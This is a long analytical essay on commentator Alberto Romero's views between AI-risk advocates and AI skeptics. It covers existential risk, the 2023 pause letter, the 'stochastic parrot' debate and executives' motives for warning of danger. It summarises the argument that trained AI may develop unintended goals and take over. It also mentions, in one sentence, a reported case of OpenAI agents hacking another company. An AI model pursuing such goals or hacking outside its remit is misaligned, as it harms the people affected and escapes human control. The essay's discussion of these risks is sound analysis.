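# Alberto Romero's position between AI-risk advocates and AI skeptics

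## Who is Alberto Romero, and which camps does he stand between?

Alberto Romero is a writer in Madrid who publishes The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about artificial intelligence and its effects on culture, business and everyday life. Before he turned to writing, he worked as a machine-learning engineer for three years, according to the notes to a podcast episode, Data Stand-UP!'s *Alberto Romero · Cambrian-AI Research* (2022). IAI, a website for philosophy and ideas, lists him as an analyst at the research firm CambrianAI. He wrote on Medium for a year and a half, then launched the newsletter in June 2022 with 700 email addresses. A year later it had almost 13,000 subscribers and 139 articles, by his own count in the newsletter's *Year One*. Readers pay $10 a month for it, and Romero writes on its "about" page that he takes no advertising, sponsors or partnerships. His funding is relevant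 to his arguments because he often explains what other people say about AI by what they have to sell.

The newsletter's name describes its aim. In *Why Smart People Can't Agree on Whether AI Is a Revolution* (2026), Romero wrote that his job is "literally" to try to close the gap between AI's enthusiasts and its skeptics. He meant the gap between people who find AI astonishing and people who consider it a toy. Public argument tends to confuse this with a
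 separate disagreement between people who think AI may end humanity and people who think that idea is ridiculous.

### How capable, and how dangerous

One question is what systems like ChatGPT can do and what their successors will do, and the other is what harm they may cause. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting it from an enormous quantity of writing. Answering the first question does not settle the second. Someone who expects machines to outthink every human being may look forward to it, while someone who thinks chatbots reason badly may fear them because employers and hospitals may rely on them anyway.

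The questions meet at one point, existential risk, which is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) sets out the usual argument for this risk in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The argument is that people can, in the not-too-distant future, build a machine vastly superior to humans in the skills needed to take over the world, and that unless they take care to give it goals that fit human values, it may develop very different ones and rank them above human welfare. The first half is a claim about ability, so anyone who rejects it has grounds to dismiss the risk of extinction, but that alone is no reason to dismiss biased software or automated fraud, which don't require such a capable machine.

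Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known existential-risk advocate, meaning someone who publicly argues that this possibility deserves urgent action. His answer to both questions is extreme, but it concerns future systems. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares say they are not worried about the AI of the day. They expect companies to eventually build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks, and they expect everyone to die if the builders use anything like current methods. According to Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, their reason is that engineers grow these systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as intended, but nobody can tell from those numbers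 what it will pursue in a new situation. Evolution favored survival and reproduction but produced creatures who crave ice cream, and training for helpfulness could misfire in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to shut down the research. Kraus finds the case unproven. He thinks alignment may be easier than they suppose, that a hostile AI might lose, and that society would probably react to trouble along the way. He also thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

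AI ethics is the research and advocacy community concerned with present harms such as bias, the use of data without consent and unaccountable companies. Its quarrel with existential-risk advocates became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Axbom (2023), in *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic*, listed what the letter left out: data breaches, harm to workers in Kenya who filter vile content, the energy used in training, and the tools' poor performance in many languages. The letter's first citation, supporting a warning about machines with "human-competitive intelligence", was to the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" to describe language models as systems that recombine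 text statistically without understanding it. Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's authors, replied that the paper describes the claim that language models have such intelligence as one of the biggest harms they cause. She therefore considers language models highly dangerous even though she rates their ability low.

Many of the letter's critics were themselves working to reduce AI's harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that these critics thought the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative risks. Romero made a similar complaint in *(M)ending the World*, an undated essay in The Algorithmic Bridge that seems to be from about May 2023, where he wrote that talk of superintelligence had pushed current problems into obscurity. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety side, cites two preliminary studies.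 Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and funding after the spring of 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially over the rest of the year. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about AI safety became more willing to support work on ethical problems. Neither study is conclusive, and the first cannot separate the letter's effect from everything else that happened in 2023. But if attention to one set of problems doesn't reduce attention to the other, the two communities Romero is trying to reconcile have less to fight over than they think.

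### Skeptics against skeptics

"AI skeptic" can mean someone who doubts AI's abilities, its dangers, or both. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts its abilities but not its dangers. The 2023 headlines of his newsletter, Marcus on AI, include "Nope, the Turing Test has not been solved" and a denial that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used a language model to look for new mathematics, was much of a milestone in scientific discovery. Axbom also names him among the signatories of the pause letter. Signing it is consistent with his doubts, because the letter asked for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", and someone who thinks the models are unreliable has good reason to oppose a race to build them.

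Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, but he rejects the extinction argument. Two experts who share these doubts can therefore disagree about a petition.

Doubts about AI's abilities also become outdated quickly, and Romero's headlines show how much has changed since Marcus wrote his. Romero's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (August 2026) covers the conjectures that AI settled that July.

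In *The Misunderstood Role of AI Skeptics* (2025), Romero divides skeptics into those who reject, on ideological grounds, any future based solely on technological progress, and those who share the industry's ambition but object to how it pursues it. He thinks readers can easily ignore the first group. He calls the second the most valuable force against the industry's appetite for power, and names three members. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, examines whether "reasoning" models really reason. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argues that intelligence means acquiring new skills, and that language models are poor at anything unlike their training data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes AI as a "normal technology" that is powerful and useful but faces practical obstacles outside the laboratory, and he sees no evidence that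 it will grow into a superintelligence. All three question the industry's claims about what AI can do, but none of them denies that AI is worth having.

This is a useful list of people to read, but a weak argument for ignoring the rest. Romero names nobody in the group he dismisses and answers none of their reasons. An objection to a future built on technology alone is about what people should value, so better software does not refute it. Axbom's complaint that a small "they" builds AI while everyone else adapts could fit either of Romero's groups, depending on who classifies it.

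He was more generous in the February 2026 essay, where he asks the reader to imagine a friend with a magic wand. You try it on a real task from your job and the result is mediocre. Your friend says you're doing it wrong and should buy the better wand for $20 a month. This wouldn't convince anyone. Romero thinks most skeptics about AI's abilities have had this experience, and that circumstances explain how they differ from enthusiasts. Some jobs contain more tasks that AI does well. Some people try again after a failure, and those who have worked with software expect to rephrase and retry. Everybody in San Francisco uses the tools, while people in Madrid mostly see them in headlines. He thinks pride also plays a part, and admits that his own once led him, as a writer, to believe AI would never write well.

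Romero's account of why honest people disagree about AI's abilities is persuasive, though he goes too far when he calls the disappointed user's perception "equally valid". As his own comparison of the two kinds of user shows, a failed attempt is poor evidence of what the tool can do for someone who persists. The larger limit is that his account doesn't explain disagreement about extinction risk. Nobody has personal experience of human extinction, and LeCun and Yudkowsky don't disagree because one of them got poor results from a chatbot. Romero needs arguments about the future to address that question.

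### The call to reconcile

Romero defends standing between the camps in *The World Must Reconcile AI Skepticism and AI Optimism*, an undated essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The essay is missing from the newsletter's lists of titles for 2022 and for January to mid-September 2025, so it probably dates from 2023 or 2024. The earlier year fits the content better, because Romero made nearly the same point in January 2023 in *4 Optimistic Takes on the Future of AI*, where he wrote that a person can believe both that AI has deep flaws and that it has great virtues "without exploding". Like several other essays on his views, both are only partly open to readers without a paid subscription.

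Romero says that people often hold beliefs about AI that "shouldn't" go together, even though they sort themselves into opposing camps: open source against closed, science against products, speed against caution, and fear of existential risk against an optimism he finds enviable and sometimes foolish. Anyone could assign Gebru, LeCun or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a side in each. He approves of mixed beliefs because AI changes so fast and unpredictably, and could do so much good and harm, that he considers one fixed stance on all of it "absurd". His own views are mixed. He sees a "non-trivial probability" that AI will do more harm than good, in both the short and the long term, if development continues in its current direction. He is unsure that the public gets an accurate picture of what AI achieves. He also thinks that AI, "done well", is among the best quests humanity has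 ever embarked on.

The two judgments are compatible because the warning of harm applies to AI's current course and the praise to a better one.

Many people who disagree about AI could accept Romero's claim. Yudkowsky and Soares also make their forecast conditional on the use of anything like current techniques, so "bad on this course" does not distinguish Romero from the most alarmed people in the debate. An optimistic engineer could agree too, since "non-trivial" might mean three percent or forty. The phrase rules out little besides certainty either way. By contrast, Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus rightly calls such confidence premature, but the figure makes Yudkowsky's position clear. Romero and Yudkowsky are also estimating different events. AI could do more harm than good even if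 everyone survived, so it would be a mistake to quote Romero's "non-trivial probability" as his estimate of existential risk.

Some of his other remarks make the middle look like a way of not answering. In the January 2023 essay, he places himself "somewhere in the middle" and invites readers to decide where exactly. In the wand essay three years later, he declines to make "judgment calls" because, he says, regular readers know his position is nuanced, but calling a position nuanced doesn't explain what it is.

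Elsewhere, though, he takes positions that could turn out wrong. He bets in *4 Optimistic Takes* that if anyone understands intelligence soon, it will be cognitive scientists, and he doubts that AI researchers will. In *(M)ending the World* he says the safest forecast is a world much like the present one. In *19 Anti-Populist Takes on AI* (2025) he grants that existential risk is a valid philosophical concern, but advises readers to treat it as marketing when executives bring it up.

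The "Reconcile" essay is most fairly read as offering a rule for holding opinions, which is to take AI one question at a time and expect to revise. The rule is sound. It forbids inferring how dangerous AI is from how impressive it is, and it forbids adopting a whole set of answers from one's friends. To get from the rule to a position on AI, Romero would have to say which harms he means and roughly how likely they are. Since he objects to unchanging stances, he would also have to say what would change his. Most importantly, he would have to explain what is wrong with "the current direction" and what "done well" requires, because what people should do depends on those answers. Signing the pause letter was a yes-or-no choice, and a reader who agreed with everything Romero wrote could have signed to get AI off a bad course or refused so as not to delay one of humanity's best quests.

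## Why does he side with AI's critics but reject their dismissal of its abilities?

Romero agrees with the AI ethics community about what is wrong with the AI industry, but thinks the community's best-known members have misjudged the industry's products. He gave both opinions in *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge. It dates from mid-May 2023, since its earliest dated comments are from May 17 (The Algorithmic Bridge, 2023).

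Romero writes that in the newsletter's early days he quoted prominent AI ethicists "all the time", partly to offset the hype and partly because he agreed with them. They complained that nobody had built a framework for holding AI companies accountable, that designers' choices led algorithms to perpetuate bias, often unintentionally, and that companies gathered data without asking or paying the people who created it. They also found discriminatory AI services already in use. Romero still agreed with all of this in 2023, and he also thinks ethicists are right to work on the problem of underpaid labor.

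Romero says that, as a white man in the European Union, he belongs to the group that AI systems discriminate against least. His attention therefore drifts to problems that could affect everybody, by which he means mass misinformation and damage to creative work rather than extinction. He has to make an effort to connect with some of the stories ethicists tell, and he values the ethicists because people in his position are unlikely to take up those cases themselves.

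The complaints still apply even though models have improved. In October 2025, INSEAD Knowledge's *The Hidden Forces Driving the AI Boom* reported that workers in emerging economies who sift toxic content for chatbots were paid under $2 an hour. In August 2026, Tangermann and Christian reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone* that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results, were giving overtly racist answers about being alone with certain groups of people.

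Romero has been less consistent on bias than on the other complaints. In his list of "anti-populist" takes from December 2025, he calls AI a slightly distorted mirror and tells people who hate the reflection that they really hate what it reflects. Two items later, he holds companies "100% responsible" for the process by which AI becomes what it is. The second remark fits his 2023 view. It is also the better of the two, because the mirror comparison leaves out the choices companies make. Google, for example, chooses its training data, its filters and which searches get a machine-written answer.

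### Losing the audience

Romero agrees with the ethicists that the threat comes from corporations and greedy executives, and that to make this case they first have to dispel the idea that AI systems have minds of their own, or soon will. His tactical objection is that they took the easiest route and ridiculed everything the systems could do. When ChatGPT arrived, anyone could try it, and people who found it useful stopped listening to the ethicists about everything else. He feared that policymakers would then follow interested parties and regulate the wrong things.

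The ridicule mostly took the form of metaphors. After "stochastic parrot" came "autocomplete on steroids", "blurry JPEG" and others, and Romero admits he "played the game too" with "eraser of the implausible". He likes these phrases because they use familiar things to show people what is wrong with an unfamiliar technology. But he complains that the ethicists never tried to popularize a metaphor that also conveyed why people were using the technology.

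To support his view, he quotes in full a statement by Kristian Lum, a professor at the University of Chicago who was active in FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Lum wrote that language models certainly pose an existential risk to the credibility of her own field if its members "keep pushing the snake oil narrative about them". She granted that the models make stupid mistakes, invent things and repeat memorized text, but she thought it absurd to conclude that they aren't powerful, since anyone with a phone could find out otherwise in ten minutes. She was willing to keep debunking particular uses, but not the technology as a whole.

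Lum's argument is stronger than the one Romero builds on it. She thinks that powerful models are more worrying than useless ones, which makes research on their harms more urgent, so ethicists can accept her argument without conceding anything. Romero instead advises ethicists to stop arguing about performance and intelligence "even if you're mostly right", because they cannot defeat the perception of millions of people. Taken literally, this is advice to drop a true claim because it is unpopular. It also conflicts with his approval of Lum, who says the claim is easy to falsify. He probably means that the ethicists are right about the models' faults but wrong to judge the models by those faults alone, which would make his advice consistent with his approval of Lum.

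The technologist Anil Dash, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), has reached the same tactical conclusion. He agrees with the substance of nearly every common critique of AI, but says that competing to phrase them scathingly has done nothing to slow adoption. The Philosophical Salon cites a 2025 report by the security company UpGuard in which over 80 percent of workers said they used AI tools that their employer had not authorized. Workers who use a tool without authorization presumably find it useful.

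These facts show that ridicule failed to stop people from using AI, but not that courtesy would have worked better, and Dash concedes that much of the adoption comes from companies bundling AI into products people already have. It is also unclear whether the critics lost public support. In August 2026 Romero (2026) published an essay titled "How America Turned Against the AI Industry". If Americans did turn against the industry while using its products, then people can like the tool and still distrust its makers, and the ethicists' jokes about ChatGPT hurt their cause less than he feared.

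He also guesses that the ethicists became so hostile because they felt unheard, because they were tired of a fight they couldn't win, and because ChatGPT's improvement had undercut their arguments. One of his readers suggested a more personal cause, frustration at hearing Google's chief executive speak of the need for AI ethicists after Google had fired one. The linguist Emily Bender, lead author of the parrot paper, writes in *Stochastic Parrots* (2026) that Google made the paper an enormous news story by firing her co-authors. Those firings gave the ethicists reason to be angry long before ChatGPT existed.

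One of those co-authors was Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". (She is not the Melanie Mitchell whom Romero praises among the skeptics.) Apart from Lum and her supporters, she is the one notable exception to his criticism, and he calls her a role model for doing and communicating AI ethics. He says the paper raised important points that remain true of all GPT-like systems, and he criticizes how people later used its title.

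### The weak link

Romero returned to the subject in *Have you also noticed that AI ethics people are more silent lately*, another essay in The Algorithmic Bridge. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it later in 2023 or afterward, because he treats GPT-4, released in March 2023, as already familiar and says that the people he described as loud in the May essay are quiet.

In this essay, Romero compares the ethicists' case to a long chain made of every argument against AI they considered sound, forgetting that one weak link could ruin it. They said that companies scrape data people created collectively and sell it back to them, then added that ChatGPT wasn't that good anyway. He thinks the second claim made the first trivial to reject.

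This is wrong as logic, because the arguments don't depend on one another. If a company took an illustrator's work without permission, it did so whether or not the resulting model is any good. It is more plausible as a description of how audiences behave. Most readers cannot check where a model's training data came from, but they can check whether it writes a decent email, and they have some reason to distrust a critic who gets that wrong. That distrust should only damage claims that people take on trust, though, not those they can check themselves, such as that a search result is racist.

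The critics' supposed silence is harder to believe. Romero offers several explanations for it, including that he had ended up in a different echo chamber, and the evidence favors that one. Grunewald found no drop in attention to AI ethics in 2023, and the critics were still active in 2026. In September, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna critiqued blog posts by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg about "superhuman AI" on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in the episode *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026). In November, Gebru gave Duran (2026) a long interview, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*.

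### Is the parrot a deepity?

Romero's factual objection would stand even if ridicule had won the critics a large following. He calls "stochastic parrot" a "deepity", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a statement that is true but trivial on one reading, and false but important if it were true on another. The statement seems profound because people hear both readings at once. Romero's example is that a human being is a bunch of atoms, which is true of what people consist of but false if it means there is nothing more to say about them. Similarly, he argues that ChatGPT is a stochastic parrot if the phrase describes how it produces text, but it isn't only that.

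In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges makes nearly the same argument, calling the parrot claim "either irrelevant or completely wrong". He thinks the parrot paper should have been at least two papers, one of which raises many valid concerns about the ethics of training and using AI. The political scientist Yascha Mounk is less patient, and in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* he treats the phrase as a slogan that people pass off as technical insight.

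*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an undated Substack essay, argues that the metaphor describes well how language models work. "Stochastic" fits the statistical method behind both their training and their use, and "parrot" fits because the servers contain no conscious creature. In the essay's view, critics of the metaphor take it as an insult when they could take it as a description.

This defense exposes a real weakness in Romero's comparison. Unlike the fact that people consist of atoms, the fact that a chatbot's fluency doesn't prove it has a mind is new to many people who use one, so they can learn something from the modest reading. But this doesn't support the stronger reading, which Romero calls false.

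The stronger reading included a prediction that later models have refuted. In his essay on the critics' silence, Romero parodies an argument with a believer in the parrot theory, who insists that the next GPT won't be able to reason however much data OpenAI gives it. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments so that memorized answers are of little help. Two months earlier, Romero had called the score of an earlier OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3 both "scandalously bad and scandalously good". Models have also settled old mathematical conjectures, whose proofs were in no training text because nobody had written them.

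A defender can answer that the paper was about meaning. A system might prove a theorem without understanding what its words refer to, if understanding them requires contact with the world. No test score can rule this out, but a claim compatible with any score doesn't help predict what the next model will be able to do. This is the "irrelevant" half of Gyges's verdict.

Even the modest reading fits current models less well than it fit those of 2021. OpenAI attributes Astra to both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, even if no human ever wrote that way. The model still produces a series of probable words, but their probability no longer depends only on how closely they resemble human writing.

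### His own doubts, and what he says of Marcus and LeCun

Romero did not follow his own advice to avoid the subject of AI's abilities. In *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (April 2025), he backed a software founder's complaint that models were improving on tests but hardly at all in practical work. He repeated his earlier argument that reasoning models can solve new problems only if those problems have a familiar "shape", and cannot think from first principles. He also cited the best models' "terrible" scores on ARC-AGI-2. Astra has since nearly completed that test's successor.

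That argument is now as outdated as the parrot comparison. But Romero was more careful than the people he criticizes, because he also wrote that the question was still open and that anyone making claims about AI's reasoning should be prudent. By September 2026 he had changed his mind. In his review, *GPT-6 Astra*, he calls the new model a "magnificent feat of human ingenuity" and says that reality is the only benchmark left. Two days earlier he had published *The AI Industry Has a Really Dark Secret You Should Know About*, an article of about 11,000 words on how a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked another company.

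Little of Romero's writing that names Marcus or LeCun is free to read. In the Astra review, he says that nobody now denies how incredible the models are, "Not even Gary Marcus!" That is a passing joke and doesn't show what he thinks of Marcus's arguments. LeCun's name comes up only briefly, in the call in The Algorithmic Bridge to reconcile the camps.

Romero is plainer about Ed Zitron, a writer known for attacking the AI industry. In the review, he says that people who keep inventing harder tests for AI are coping but at least do something useful, which he won't say for Zitron. When a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge asked in 2025 what he had against Zitron, he answered that Zitron proposes no alternative, just wants to see the current thing destroyed, and is too caustic. None of this bears on whether Zitron is right, since a critic can be caustic and offer no alternative but still be correct.

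Romero was more receptive to Melanie Mitchell in the same comments. She wrote that she would rather be called an AI scientist than an AI skeptic, because a scientist's job is to test claims, especially her own. Romero agreed at once and adopted the term.

### When the claims are the harm

The ethicists' best reply to the tactical objection is that exaggerated claims about AI's abilities are themselves harmful, as Gebru said when she answered the pause letter. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to no coherent set of technologies, existing or near, and traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources. Duran introduces his interview with Gebru by asking whether the story of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. If investors and governments commit money, land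 and electricity to data centers because they believe that story, somebody has to dispute it. An ethicist who took Romero's advice and kept quiet about AI's performance would concede the premise behind that spending.

This is a good answer to Romero's 2023 argument. It is weaker now, because many claims about AI's abilities that were inflated then have since become true. It still applies to forecasts of how AI will change the world, which Romero himself disputes. In the Astra review, he asks whether the model will raise global GDP by 10 percent this year, or even by 5, and predicts that people will be slow to change their lives however clever the machine is. A year earlier, in *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry*, Romero (2025) wrote "as a supporter" and listed urgent problems that he thought the industry was neglecting. His practice is therefore better than his advice, because he attacks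 what executives promise without telling users that their tool is worthless. An ethicist could do the same.

Critics can also build a case that doesn't depend on how capable AI is. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* argues that applications may change while the technology remains incapable of accountability. *Artificial Power*, AI Now Institute's 2025 report on the industry's dominance, warns that accepting Big Tech's course as inevitable would disenfranchise much of the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Romero had asked for just this kind of argument, but the report's sentence ends with "it often doesn't", the kind of aside he had asked critics to leave out.

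A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge objected to Romero's framing. The reader wrote that AI ethics is a bet that AI can help people flourish if they use it properly, not a bet against AI, so anyone who wants AI to strengthen human agency is at heart an AI ethicist. "Oh, I agree", Romero replied. He said he had nothing against AI ethics in principle, but he distinguished what the field should be from what some of its most vocal members are doing, or how they are doing it.

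With that, Romero concedes the reader's point and narrows the charge to a few people, whom he won't identify. In the May essay he says their names are "irrelevant" because the public sees ethicists as a single bloc. But leaving out the names encourages readers to blame the bloc, and so does a title with the claim that no one wants AI ethics anymore. The omission also weakens his factual objection. He accuses the ethicists of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. To show that, he would need to quote someone doing both. Without a quotation, readers can't tell whether the ethicists he has in mind ever said that ChatGPT was useless, or only that it doesn't understand what it writes.

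## Why did he doubt warnings of extinction, and whose warnings does he distrust?

Romero's first objection to warnings of extinction was that nobody knew enough to make them with confidence. He set it out on May 5, 2023, days after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Hinton had championed neural networks since the 1980s, when most of the field preferred other methods, and systems like ChatGPT build on that work. In *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, Romero (2023) all but calls him the Einstein of artificial intelligence, but he thought most journalists had misunderstood what Hinton was saying.

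Romero says a warning has three parts: how afraid the expert is, how many other experts agree, and how confident the expert is that the fear will come true. In his view, people had noticed the first two and missed the third. He writes of Hinton, "He's not worried because he knows, but because he doesn't know." Romero's reasoning is that researchers barely understand the systems they have, so they can't say much about later ones.

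Yudkowsky is frightened because an argument has convinced him that disaster is coming, while Hinton, as Romero describes him, is frightened because he can't tell what is coming. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Hinton's resignation as support for Yudkowsky's forecast.

Romero also says that Yudkowsky has warned about extinction for far longer than Hinton, but "he's not an AI expert" and is less respected. This is a fair comparison of their careers, since Hinton built neural networks while Yudkowsky mostly wrote about what advanced AI might do. But it fits badly with the rest of the essay. If neither Hinton nor anyone else knows what to expect, then skill at building these systems has not taught anyone to forecast them, and it is a poor reason to trust one forecaster over another. The credentialed experts also disagree, since Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun,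 and only LeCun thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. Yudkowsky's argument about what training does to a machine's goals has to be judged on its merits, and Romero's remark doesn't address it.

### What follows from not knowing

At the end of that month, Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30*, Romero doubted the comparison with atomic bombs, because physicists had centuries of tested theory behind them. He asked what AI researchers know about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can match people at most intellectual tasks) or its dangers. He believed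 the signers were sincere and saw themselves as the new Manhattan Project scientists, but he wondered whether this was a matter of "self-responsibility or of self-importance".

He is right that AI has no comparable theory. But a good theory can rule out dangers as well as predict them, so the lack of one weakens reassurances as much as warnings. The same issue of the newsletter quotes LeCun, who said that nobody has a credible blueprint for human-level AI and that once somebody does, "we will come up with ways to make it safe", and Chollet, who said that no existing model or technique could pose a risk of extinction, however far one extrapolates. Romero lists both among the replies worth listening to and doesn't ask how either man could be so sure, even though LeCun was vouching for the safety of a machine he said nobody knew how to build.

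Not knowing the chance of extinction doesn't settle what to do, either. Suppose we can only say that it's between one in a thousand and one in five. Anywhere in that range, someone who predicts survival will probably be right, but some precautions would still be worth taking. In the simplest calculation, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that loss. Human extinction is such a large loss that even a small reduction could justify a lot of spending. But nobody knows how much a given precaution would help, and a six-month pause might have helped very little.

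An advocate of precaution also needs some reason to take this catastrophe seriously, because there are many imaginary ones that people can't strictly rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a reason in their account of how training can produce goals that nobody intended. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics project at the University of Texas, judged that the contingencies in their argument "deeply handicap" it, but felt qualified to assess only their chapter on how authorities play down disasters, which uses Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as examples. A plausible but unproven mechanism justifies research and testing, and perhaps a pause, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that everyone will die.

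### The pause he expected to fail

Romero had already defended precaution that spring in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work*, written soon after the pause letter appeared. The letter's request was fairly narrow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. Romero agreed with the letter's intention, "but not completely with the premises", and predicted that it would fail whatever its merits.

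His reason was that people seldom make a sacrifice because of a prediction, and learn to avoid a danger only after it has hurt them. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but the United States built them and dropped two, and people concluded only after many thousands of deaths that it might have been better not to. He thought OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also accepted that the risks were real but would carry on until something went badly wrong, and that it might take an event like Hiroshima to convince the most stubborn people.

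In the essay, Romero criticizes people who wanted to go faster more harshly than those who wanted to stop. Daniel Jeffries had argued that technology gets safer only through contact with the real world. Romero asks readers to apply this to nuclear weapons: "Good on paper. Terrible in hindsight." He also says that pointing out that nothing bad has happened yet is a very poor argument, since a risk is by definition a harm that hasn't happened. He thinks it unwise to dismiss as fearmongers people who have spent much of their working lives on the subject. That defense fits Yudkowsky better than Hinton, who had never voiced such fears in public before, as Romero notes in the May essay.

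Romero then responds to a reader, Phil Tanny, who asks whether any reasonable benefit could compensate for one more risk to human survival. Romero says the answer has to be no, because any benefit people might name is speculative. The danger is speculative too, so he needs a reason to treat the two differently. The best one is that people can still get a delayed benefit later but cannot recover from extinction. He comes close to saying this when he writes that if the pessimists are right, "we may not have a second chance". He then adds that he "might not think this will happen". In the spring of 2023, he leaned toward thinking extinction unlikely, thought the risk wasn't worth taking, and expected humanity to take it anyway.

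Romero was right that the laboratories wouldn't stop. His explanation is less certain, because people remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the others. He also leaves out competition. One commenter on the essay asked what would have happened if the Americans had refrained from building the bomb and Germany had gone ahead. A company or country can keep developing a technology it fears because it fears a rival's lead more, which is different from the arrogance Romero describes.

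In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, backs the request because "it will be too late" if the groundwork isn't laid in advance. He also quotes OpenAI as saying that development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Romero's prediction has yet to face a real test. The letter looks like the foresight he thought people lacked, but the signers asked for the means to slow down later, which is much easier than slowing down.

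### The threats he took more seriously

In a 2023 essay on AI ethics in The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero says in an aside that misinformation and damage to creative work are "more realistic threats" than extinction. He grants that AI caused neither problem, and quotes the writer Stephen Marche's view that they are "political rather than technological". But he worries that AI could worsen them in ways nobody can prepare for.

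The forecast about creative work has held up reasonably well. In December 2025 Romero cited a study in which the marketing firm Graphite concluded that AI now produces more articles than people do. He wrote that AI was destroying the scarcity that gave average professionals a career.

Yet "more realistic" is a judgment of probability, and he made it within two weeks of arguing that nobody knows what to expect. He can defend it by pointing out that misinformation already existed and extinction by AI had no precedent. That makes misinformation more likely, but which problem deserves more effort also depends on how bad each would be.

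### What executives stand to gain

By 2025 Romero was writing less about what the people giving warnings knew and more about what they wanted. In the December list, he says existential risk is a valid concern but explains why he treats it as marketing when executives bring it up. Coming from them, it sounds to him like a plan to build "a regulatory moat" around a future monopoly, and he thinks outsiders can rarely tell sincere warnings from self-serving ones. He admits that this approach will hurt researchers who speak in good faith.

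The supposed moat would come from a law that requires every developer of a powerful model to pay for outside tests, file reports and employ lawyers. Compliance costs a giant and a start-up similar amounts, but the giant can spread the cost over billions of dollars in revenue, while the start-up may never launch. An established company can therefore profit from such a law, and frightened politicians are more likely to pass one. Cal Newport reports in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* that the investor David Sacks has accused Anthropic of stoking fear to gain this advantage. Newport suggests that warnings could also make the technology look powerful before a share offering, or attract engineers from a culture where talk of doom is common. The need for investors is real. Romero's July 2025 essay on losing trust in the industry cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI didn't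 expect positive cash flow until 2029.

But the previous item on Romero's list weakens the charge. There he says that regulation favors incumbents who can afford lawyers, its absence favors scammers who ignore safety, and neither helps the "little guy". If he is right, the fact that a safety law would suit OpenAI is not a reason to oppose the law, let alone evidence that the danger is imaginary.

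A speaker's stake in a claim affects how strongly it counts as evidence, but doesn't make it false. Say a reader puts the chance of some danger at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. She then hears a warning from a researcher who would be four times as likely to give it if the danger were real. Her odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17 percent. If the warning instead comes from an executive who would give it either way because it is profitable, she has no reason to raise or lower her estimate from 5 percent. Romero's advice is therefore sound if it means ignoring the executive, but not if it means concluding that there is less to fear.

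His default also seems to risk the worse mistake. If the concern is as valid as he says, people may lose far more by dismissing a real warning as marketing than by believing marketing, which may give a few companies a protected market.

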